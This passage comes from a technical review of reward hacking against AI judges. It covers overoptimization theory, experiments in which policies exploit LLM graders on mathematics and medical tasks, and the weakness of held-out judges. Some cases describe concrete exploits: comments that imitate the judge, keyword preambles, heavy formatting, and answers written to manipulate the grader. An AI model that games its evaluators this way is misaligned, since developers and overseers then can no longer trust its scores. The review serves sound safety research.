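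Kwa and colleagues obtain a similar result for a developer who keeps only answers that score above a threshold. If the judge's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold far enough returns average quality to its starting level, because extreme scores then almost always come from extreme errors. If the tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises with the threshold without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang in which a heavier tail makes optimization first useless and eventually harmful, so that each further step lowers quality.

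These theorems show that bad policies exist within a small divergence, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together. Best-of-n cannot raise the probability of rare answers as selectively as those policies do, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores.

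A bounded score also rules out the catastrophic case. A pairwise verdict lies between 0 and 1, so a policy trained directly on its win rate cannot benefit from one answer with an enormous score. It can still benefit from bad answers that win nearly every comparison, as the refusing writer's did.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. The researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with a small open reward model and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the scores were close to normally distributed, though Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found only modest gains, on text that the chat model would almost never write. Using the best of these sequences in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence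 from the chat model by more than 13 nats and raised the average score by about 0.02.

When the judge's error has light tails, a penalty is guaranteed to work only if the error is also independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is. They give a counterexample in which quality has a standard normal distribution. The judge is exactly right about answers more than one standard deviation from the average, but its errors on middling answers have mean 0 and variance 4. The judge is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. But the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers with large errors in their favor, so strong selection returns average quality to its level before selection.

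### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made this a quantitative subject with an experiment at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to track true quality as selection pressure increased, but human labels would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of its verdicts to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each small model then served as the judge for best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning, with a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty.

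As selection pressure increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the training judge's score continued to rise. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score's gain:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β·log d)

The coefficient α determines how quickly selection helps at first, β determines how quickly the benefit disappears, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving β would double the peak's height and its distance from the start. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gradually. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results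 up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger training judges were harder to exploit. For both methods, β fell smoothly as the judge grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so the judge's size affected only how quickly the benefit disappeared. More preference data also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size.

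Gao and colleagues also tried a larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, and it did not exploit the judge more. It gained less than the smaller policy but peaked at almost the same divergence, with a similar gap between the two scores. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

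The normal model can't explain the fall in quality, since under it a higher judge score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues associate the milder loss that the model does predict with α. They attribute β mainly to answers outside the range the judge was trained on, where a feature such as length may no longer correlate with quality. Kwa and colleagues offer a compatible explanation. They think the features that lead a judge to greatly overrate an answer also tend to make it worse, which would violate the independence assumption in their reassuring theorem.

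Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and training judges with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where K is the divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further divergence has little left to gain and risks exploiting the judge. Data therefore buys protection slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

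Some later work repeats the rise-then-fall pattern, and some departs from it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to GPT-4 win rates for methods such as DPO. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which quality may also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports one experiment on legal reasoning in which accuracy was already falling over the first three checkpoints measured.

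The largest limitation of the 2022 experiment is that the gold model stood in for human judgment. It shared an architecture with the training judges, and the curves measure only how far those judges departed from it. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can also depart from what people really want, for instance when labellers choose an answer that merely looks right, but their setup leaves out this source of error.

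### What moderate selection can achieve

The main objection to the sceptical view is that selecting on a good judge improves quality, as long as the selection stops in time. The sceptics' own evidence supports this. When a judge whose scores have a 0.8 correlation with true quality picks the best of 16 draws, the true win rate is 87%, and the gold scores in the 2022 experiment rose before they fell.

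Sriraman and Block give the objection a theorem. Let ε be the rate at which the judge disagrees with true quality about pairs of ordinary answers. They compare best-of-n with any better policy one might hope to match, and show that its true win rate falls short by at most a constant times

n × ε × log(1/ε) + (a term that shrinks as n grows)

The first term is the loss from exploiting the judge. The second is the loss from drawing too few answers to find one as good as the better policy's. If ε is small and n balances the two terms, no other way of sampling and scoring answers can guarantee a much better result. Earlier theory found best-of-n worse than more complicated methods, but it measured average reward. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural goal for open-ended work.

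The theorem supports much of the sceptics' case. Its first term grows with n, so the guarantee weakens under heavy selection even with a good judge. Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random among the top 1/M of the answers by score, which prevents the loss from growing with n, but the developer still has to choose M. Average quality can also fall even when ε is small, because a win rate doesn't measure how bad a losing answer is.

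Choosing n or M well requires some knowledge of true quality, which the judge's win rate cannot provide. In the three-answer example, four draws were about the best choice and a hundred were much worse, yet the judge's win rate rose from 73% at four draws to 96% at a hundred. A developer can reasonably use a judge to choose answers, but needs another measure to tell whether this improves them and when to stop.

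## How fast and how far training exploits a judge

To measure how far a judge's verdicts drift from quality, researchers need tasks whose correct answers they know but can keep out of training. They usually use mathematics problems. The judge's verdict on each solution becomes the reward, while a separate program compares the final answer with the known one without affecting training. The difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy then shows the exploitation directly. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tracks this difference through training.

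### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang ran the most systematic of these experiments on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The two policies were open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief fine-tuning on worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 problems kept out of training. Eight small open models served as judges. Each read a problem and a solution, but not the reference answer, and judged whether the final answer was correct. The reward was higher the more strongly the judge favoured "yes". Wang trained each pairing of policy and judge two to four times, using GRPO for 150 to 250 steps with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

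For each pairing, Wang fixed the acceptance threshold at the level where the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training. The table compares acceptance and accuracy at the start and after 150 steps. The AUC is the probability that, before training, the judge scored a random correct answer from that policy above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column gives how much of its initial resistance to wrong answers the judge had lost late in training:

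lost resistance = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the false-positive rate before training and F the rate in steps 101 to 150. With the smaller policy and the 3B Qwen2.5 judge, for example, the rate went from 27% to 86%, a loss of about four fifths.

| Policy | Judge | AUC | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Lost resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
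| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |
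| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | not recorded | 61% → 47% | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 0.80 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 0.97 |

The share of answers the judge accepted rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy never rose by more than four points during training, which is about one standard error. The worst judge, the 1B OLMo-2, ended up accepting nearly every answer from a model that solved 2% of the problems. Even the best judge, the 7B Qwen2.5, accepted 11 or 12 points more of each policy's answers after training, although accuracy had not changed.

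A flat accuracy curve might only mean that models this small had little to gain from this kind of training. To check this, Wang repeated the training with true answers as the reward and tested the resulting policies on 500 problems. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve under the judges was caused by the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the noise, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. Its decline can be, because it finished at 32% with true answers as the reward, against 9% and 2% under the two judges with the lowest AUC.

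Accuracy looked more encouraging during training. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the share of correct answers among the training samples rose at first, in the smaller policy's case from about 22% to between 29% and 47%. Training samples are drawn at random, and at the start they were much less accurate than the answers each model gave when it always picked the most probable next word. In the four rising cases that Wang checked, accuracy rose mostly because training made the samples cluster around those answers, not because the model became more able. After 50 steps with the 3B Qwen2.5 judge, the larger policy's random samples were correct 23 percentage points more often, while its most-probable-word answers had improved by 3.5 points, again within the noise. The same thing happened when true answers were the reward.

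The wrong answers that the judges accepted look like ordinary mistakes. In one accepted by the 7B judge, the model correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but adds these up to 31. Wang and an AI agent read 220 such answers and found a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Length bias doesn't explain why the judges accepted these wrong answers, since in 11 of the 12 pairings they were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

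### Does the gap or the judge set the pace?

Training exploited some judges within 20 steps, while others resisted exploitation for more than 100. There are two competing explanations for the difference. The gap account attributes it to the judge's ability relative to the policy's, and the judge account to how well the judge distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of who wrote them. Which explanation is right matters to developers who use an existing model to train its successor, because successful training makes the policy more capable than the judge.

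Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give the gap account in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Their paper is mainly about a remedy, but its baseline matters here because the models are much larger than Wang's. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems, and the policy started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge.

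The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The same model trained on true answers reached 77.3%. The policy had learned to insert comments that looked like the judge's own remarks. They appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it sooner. This result fits the gap account and the judge account equally well, because the change widened the gap by making the judge worse. They also had the judge compare two solutions instead of grading one, which is closer to how a win rate works. The policy exploited the comparisons faster than the single grades.

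Telling the accounts apart takes pairings in which the judge with the larger lead over its policy is also the less accurate judge. Wang named two such contrasts before running most of the experiments, and measured the lead as

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

| Contrast | Policy and judge | Gap | Steps until half the resistance was lost | Lost resistance late in training |
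|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B policy, Qwen2.5 3B judge | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B policy, Qwen2.5 7B judge | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B policy, Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B policy, Qwen2.5 3B judge | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

Training exploited the judge with the larger lead 3.5 times sooner than the other judge in one comparison and 1.9 times sooner in the second, and by the end had exploited it more deeply in both. The gap account predicts that the judge with the larger lead should take at least as long to exploit.

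Across all 12 pairings, the judge's AUC has a Spearman rank correlation of −0.69 with lost resistance (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so more accurate judges tended to be exploited less deeply. The gap's correlation is only −0.30, and its interval includes zero. However, the two measures overlap too much to conclude that the judge's AUC explains the depth of exploitation better than the gap does. The gap is the judge's AUC on a different scale minus a constant for the policy, so the two measures rank the judges identically for any one policy, and there are only two policies. The interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, and Wang notes that the intervals are too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies. Neither measure's correlation with the speed of exploitation is distinguishable from zero.

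The experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, the case that the gap account mostly concerns. Eleven of the 12 pairings had a judge at least as large as its policy. The exception, the 0.6B Qwen3 judge, could solve 58.5% of the problems, almost as many as its policy. Wang saw no sign of a gap effect in that pairing, but the judge chosen for comparison had already lost 97% of its resistance, so a weaker judge could hardly have done worse.

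Other work gives more support to the judge account. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. They measured exploitation as the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the judge that three stronger models all marked as unsatisfied. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it also started near 39% and rose by about the same amount. With the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the 7B policy's share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

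Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy exploited its judge no more than a smaller one did, although Wang notes that they also mentioned internal results that contradicted this. On present evidence, improving the judge is the surer way to slow exploitation, at least while the judge is roughly as capable as the policy.

Judges' resistance to exploitation varied with model family as well as size. In each of Wang's three families with more than one judge, the larger judge was exploited less deeply, but among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the lost resistance ranged from 0.37 for Qwen2.5 to 0.85 for OLMo-2. A judge's accuracy can also be a misleading guide to its resistance if the researcher measures accuracy on the wrong kind of answer.

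### Predicting which flaw training will find

Training may never exploit a serious flaw in a judge. GRPO reinforces only what the policy writes, so a type of bad answer that always fools the judge does no harm if the policy never produces it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) turns this observation into a prediction that a developer can make before training starts.

Their judges had an easier job than Wang's, because they saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. Some of them nevertheless accepted replies with no mathematical content, such as stray symbols, an opening phrase with nothing after it, or a bare claim to be correct. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of such non-answers. For each kind they measured how often the starting policy wrote it, which they call its propensity, and how often the judge accepted it. The exposure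 is the number of rewarded non-answers of that kind to expect in one training step:

exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

In one run, the policy wrote 256 answers per step. About 2.1% of them were unsupported claims of authority that the answer was right, and the judge accepted 61% of these, for an exposure of about 3.3 accepted non-answers per step (256 × 0.021 × 0.61). The judge accepted a second kind of non-answer 90% of the time, but only 0.6% of answers were of this kind, so its exposure was about 1.4. The policy began exploiting the first kind at step 60 and never exploited the second.

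Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy against seven judges in 36 main runs, and the policy exploited the judge in 12 of them. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in only 2. Lyu and colleagues then set up six runs in which exposure and one of its two components predicted different patterns. They recorded the predictions in advance, and the one based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

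Exposure also predicts fairly well when exploitation begins. In the 12 main runs, the first exploited pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by then. If the number of rewards needed is roughly fixed, doubling the exposure should halve the time before exploitation begins, and the fitted relationship is very close to that. In six runs, however, another pattern later became more common, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

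Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, those that the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, seven had exploitation on the hard prompts alone and none on the easy prompts alone. The judges were no more gullible on hard prompts, and accepted 14.7% of non-answers on both kinds. The difference comes from the way GRPO compares answers within a group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

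√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The factor of 7/8 appears because this version of GRPO uses the sample standard deviation. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard prompts and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard prompt but only 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one. Most honest attempts at a hard prompt fail, so a non-answer that the judge accepts scores well above the average for its group.

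A second effect works in the same direction. Training favours a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in the group. A non-answer that the judge accepts 61% of the time does far better than average on hard prompts, but no better than average on easy ones, where honest attempts usually succeed.

These results also help explain why a judge's accuracy can fail to predict whether training will exploit it. One judge was a version of another that its developers had fine-tuned to check mathematics. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, 97.9% to 93.3%, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard prompts and exploited the original in only one. Wang's AUC predicted exploitation better because it was measured on the same kind of wrong solution that training later exploited. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the exploits were replies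 that hardly ever occurred among the ordinary answers used to measure accuracy.

Non-answers were so rare that Lyu and colleagues had to plant them by fine-tuning the policy on examples. Only 19 of the untouched model's 174,760 answers were non-answers of any of the 14 kinds. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than for any pattern that a policy exploited first. The planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the six later ones. Three control runs without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The study is good evidence about which flaw a policy exploits first, but it doesn't show how often policies exploit such flaws without planted examples.

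Wang's policies needed nothing planted in them, because most of the solutions they wrote were already wrong. The smaller policy wrote 64 answers per step, and about 76% of them were wrong at the start of training. The 3B judge accepted 27% of wrong answers, or roughly 13 per step. These contained many different mistakes rather than a single pattern, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with an exposure of 3.3, but it suggests why exploitation of ordinary errors can start within a few dozen steps.

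Consistent errors in a judge also do more lasting damage than isolated ones. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or abstain, using 814 runs. When the judge wrongly rewarded one answer, the model memorised it for that question only. But one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained with it refused 98% of new questions of that type.

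### Two cases from practice

The next two cases of exploitation turned up in studies of other things. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) compared reward schemes for four models across 16 training runs, and one run looked wrong. In that run, Qwen3-4B's only reward came from GPT-4o, which compared the model's answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset with the correct answers. The model's score on a separate set of factual questions, SimpleQA, stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. The model had never trained on SimpleQA, but GPT-4o judged its answers there too.

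Su checked a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but 85% of those did not contain the reference answer. Only 6.7% of all the answers contained it, slightly fewer than the untrained model's 8.0%. Five repeat gradings gave nearly identical results, so the errors were not due to random variation in the judge. Su does not explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

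The change was in the layout. The model now wrote headings, bullet points and sections of invented context. To test whether layout alone could sway the judge, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat other models' answers in a similar style without changing their content, and their scores rose by 7 to 13 points. The test would be more convincing if the post reported a check that the content had stayed the same.

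Su then switched to a much shorter judging prompt and has not seen the problem since. This is fairly weak evidence that the new prompt is better, because the old one had failed in only one run of 16. If the risk had stayed the same, there would still be about a 36% chance of seeing no failures in another 16 runs. The old judge also had 15 runs without trouble, so a series of clean runs does not establish that a judge is sound.

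The other case, described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), involved no training. In a system for reviewing contracts, one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. Part of the score came from a judge that compared the reviewer's written reasons with those of a human expert. The first model added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms this judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change.

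The size of that jump is uncertain because Wahi reports single runs with models from one family, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. In a set that small, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, but 80.0% of 13 is not a whole number, so the two figures may come from different sets of cases. The mechanism still matters, because anyone who edits a prompt until a judge approves is applying selection pressure, even if the model's weights are frozen.

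### From mathematics to open-ended answers

Most of this evidence comes from small models and mathematics. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score for an open-ended answer as a mix of true quality, bias and noise. Researchers had to use mathematics because there they can check true quality separately and see which part of the score is growing. For a letter or a piece of advice, they usually have only the total. Wang and Lyu and colleagues also trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, though many developers would use one, and their judges had at most 35 billion parameters.

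Researchers studying open-ended answers use a stronger judge in place of the truth, and they also find exploitation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, the study by Liu and colleagues that produced the refusing writer, reports severe exploitation of judges that gave verdicts without reasoning first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes policies trained on medical and science questions that learned to satisfy the training judge without improving their answers, as rated by a stronger judge.

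Mahmoud and colleagues report the most detailed results. When they trained a policy with the weak judge, the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy exploited mundane grading errors. The judge gave full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted an answer that covered the right topic without making the required statement. The stronger judge made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

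The study's most troubling result for open-ended work came from training against the stronger judge, which the policy barely exploited in the sense measured so far. Three leading models compared the trained policy's medical answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when asked only which answer was better. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little penalised errors or padding. A judge can therefore apply its criteria correctly and still reward worse answers, which can't happen in mathematics when the only criterion is whether the final answer is right.

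It is unclear whether exploitation in ordinary chat is faster or slower than in these experiments. Wang's policies started out wrong most or much of the time, so the judge accepted many errors that training could then reinforce, while a good chatbot's answers to everyday requests are mostly acceptable from the start. If the effect of difficulty carries over, exploitation in chat should be concentrated on requests the model handles badly. On the other hand, Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling persuasive or flattering answers from sound ones where no objective standard exists, and style matters more in a letter than in an arithmetic problem. No one yet knows the false-positive rate for chat, because measuring it requires an independent way to identify bad answers, and the only one available at scale is another judge.

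## Whether a judge left out of training can check the result

The usual safeguard against judge exploitation is to train on one judge and evaluate with another. Training moves the policy towards features the training judge overrates, and a second judge with different weaknesses should not overrate them.

*Rubric Dropout* grades the policy's answers to a separate set of questions every 20 training steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the two scores is a warning sign that the policy is exploiting the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used the unanimous verdicts of a held-out panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference. The three models scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 when measured against human graders of medical and science answers, about as well as human graders agree with one another.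 Both studies treat the stronger judge as a better reference that can still be wrong.

How much protection this gives depends on whether the two judges make the same errors. Suppose, as in the earlier normal model, that a share λ of the variance in the training judge's scores reflects true quality. Let the held-out judge's errors have the same variance, and let ρ be the correlation between the two judges' errors. If selection raises the training judge's average score by Δ, then

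true gain = λΔ

gain under the held-out judge = λΔ + ρ(1 − λ)Δ

When λ = 0.25, a quarter of the gain measured by the training judge is real and the rest is error. A held-out judge whose errors are independent of the training judge's (ρ = 0) measures only the real quarter. At ρ = 0.5, it measures 62.5% of the gain, and 60% of what it measures is error. At ρ = 1, it measures the same gain as the training judge, including all of the error. Random noise differs from judge to judge, so ρ comes from biases that the judges share.

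Judges share many errors even when nobody has trained a policy against them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine judges' verdicts with known labels and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of two judges. If k judges have an average error correlation φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes, which here is about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, 51 in all, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. About half of these shared mistakes were of one kind, wrongly choosing the label "contradiction", so the judges were mostly wrong in the same direction.

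### A gold judge that missed the exploit

In the study behind the refusing writer, a held-out judge revealed exploitation in some runs but not in others. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained some to score answers directly. They trained the others, the reasoning judges, to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning before scoring, then improved them through reinforcement learning.

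These judges supplied the rewards to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts throughout training but did not contribute to the rewards.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the highest possible score from the training judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed this decline and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues tried giving that judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold judge, and separately tried a divergence penalty at four strengths, but the policies exploited the judge in every case. The gold judge was an effective safeguard here, because anyone monitoring its scores would have noticed the exploitation.

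With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The Llama policy had turned into the refusing writer, but a developer would naturally have concluded from the scores that reasoning judges had solved the problem. The gold judge's instructions already told it to give very poor scores to answers written to manipulate it. The judge still missed this pattern after Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to target it.

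A training judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict which outcome followed. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Did the gold judge's scores reveal exploitation? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | yes |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only to match scores | 85.1 | yes |
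| 8B, reasoning, trained only to match scores | 86.0 | yes |
| 4B, reasoning, trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | no |
| 8B, reasoning, trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | no |

The most informative comparison is between the two 4B judges, because their agreement with the gold judge differed by less than a point. Only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning led to exploits that also worked on the gold judge. Imitation may have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its strengths, so the same exploits worked on both. The other judges may also have had cruder flaws that the policies found first, after which training no longer pushed them to find subtler ones.

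The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard-V2, even though that judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time, and the prompts come from a different source. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, which are mostly software and mathematics problems, but this was still slightly above the score of the much larger Qwen3-32B.

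Liu and colleagues then trained another Llama policy with a pairwise reasoning judge, and it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts after the benchmark's correction for style. This policy also relied on text aimed at the judge. Without the correction, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%, so the correction removed only a small part of the inflation.

The benchmark results support only limited conclusions, for two reasons. The policies trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not reach similar scores, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same company, OpenAI, and may share training methods or data. The benchmark's other default judge, Google's Gemini 2.5, would have been a better test of whether the exploit works across companies, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce.

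### Wrong answers that fool other families

School mathematics allows a cleaner test. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou used DPO to train Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts, which it gave without seeing the correct answers. After two rounds, the model approved 94% of its own answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap between approval and accuracy did not widen when Zhou chose the training pairs by correctness instead, so the judge's verdicts, not DPO itself, caused it to widen.

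Zhou then gave the same answers to judges not used in training. The table shows one of three runs. The last column estimates the overall approval a developer would have seen, by combining each judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers with the policy's accuracy.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% → 91% | 72% → 92% |
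| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 66% → 85% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 65% → 80% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 81% → 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 54% → 58% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, unanimous | 44% → 55% | 50% → 57% |

Every judge's scores would have shown an improvement, although there was none. Llama's came closest to the truth, rising about 5 points, compared with 20 for the training judge. A developer who compared the two rises would have had reason to be suspicious, but one who relied on Llama alone would have recorded a small gain. Llama had also lost most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Before training, it accepted correct answers 27 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and afterwards the gap was only 8 points.

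The panel of three families accepted an answer only if all its members did, but it still accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers across three runs, and 55% in the best run.

Using the panel as the training judge raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. A policy that has to satisfy three judges at once may learn errors that convince other judges too.

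### How large the gap can get

The gap between approval and accuracy has a simple upper limit. With accuracy a, a judge that accepts correct answers at rate T and wrong ones at rate F gives

gap = aT + (1 − a)F − a = (1 − a)F − a(1 − T)

The last term only reduces the gap, and F cannot exceed 1, so

gap ≤ 1 − a

The limit is no more than the fact that approval cannot exceed 100%. It applies equally to training judges, held-out judges and panels. It is useful because it shows how much room for exploitation a task offers. Zhou compared the limit with the gap measured after training:

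| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics, reasoning allowed | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

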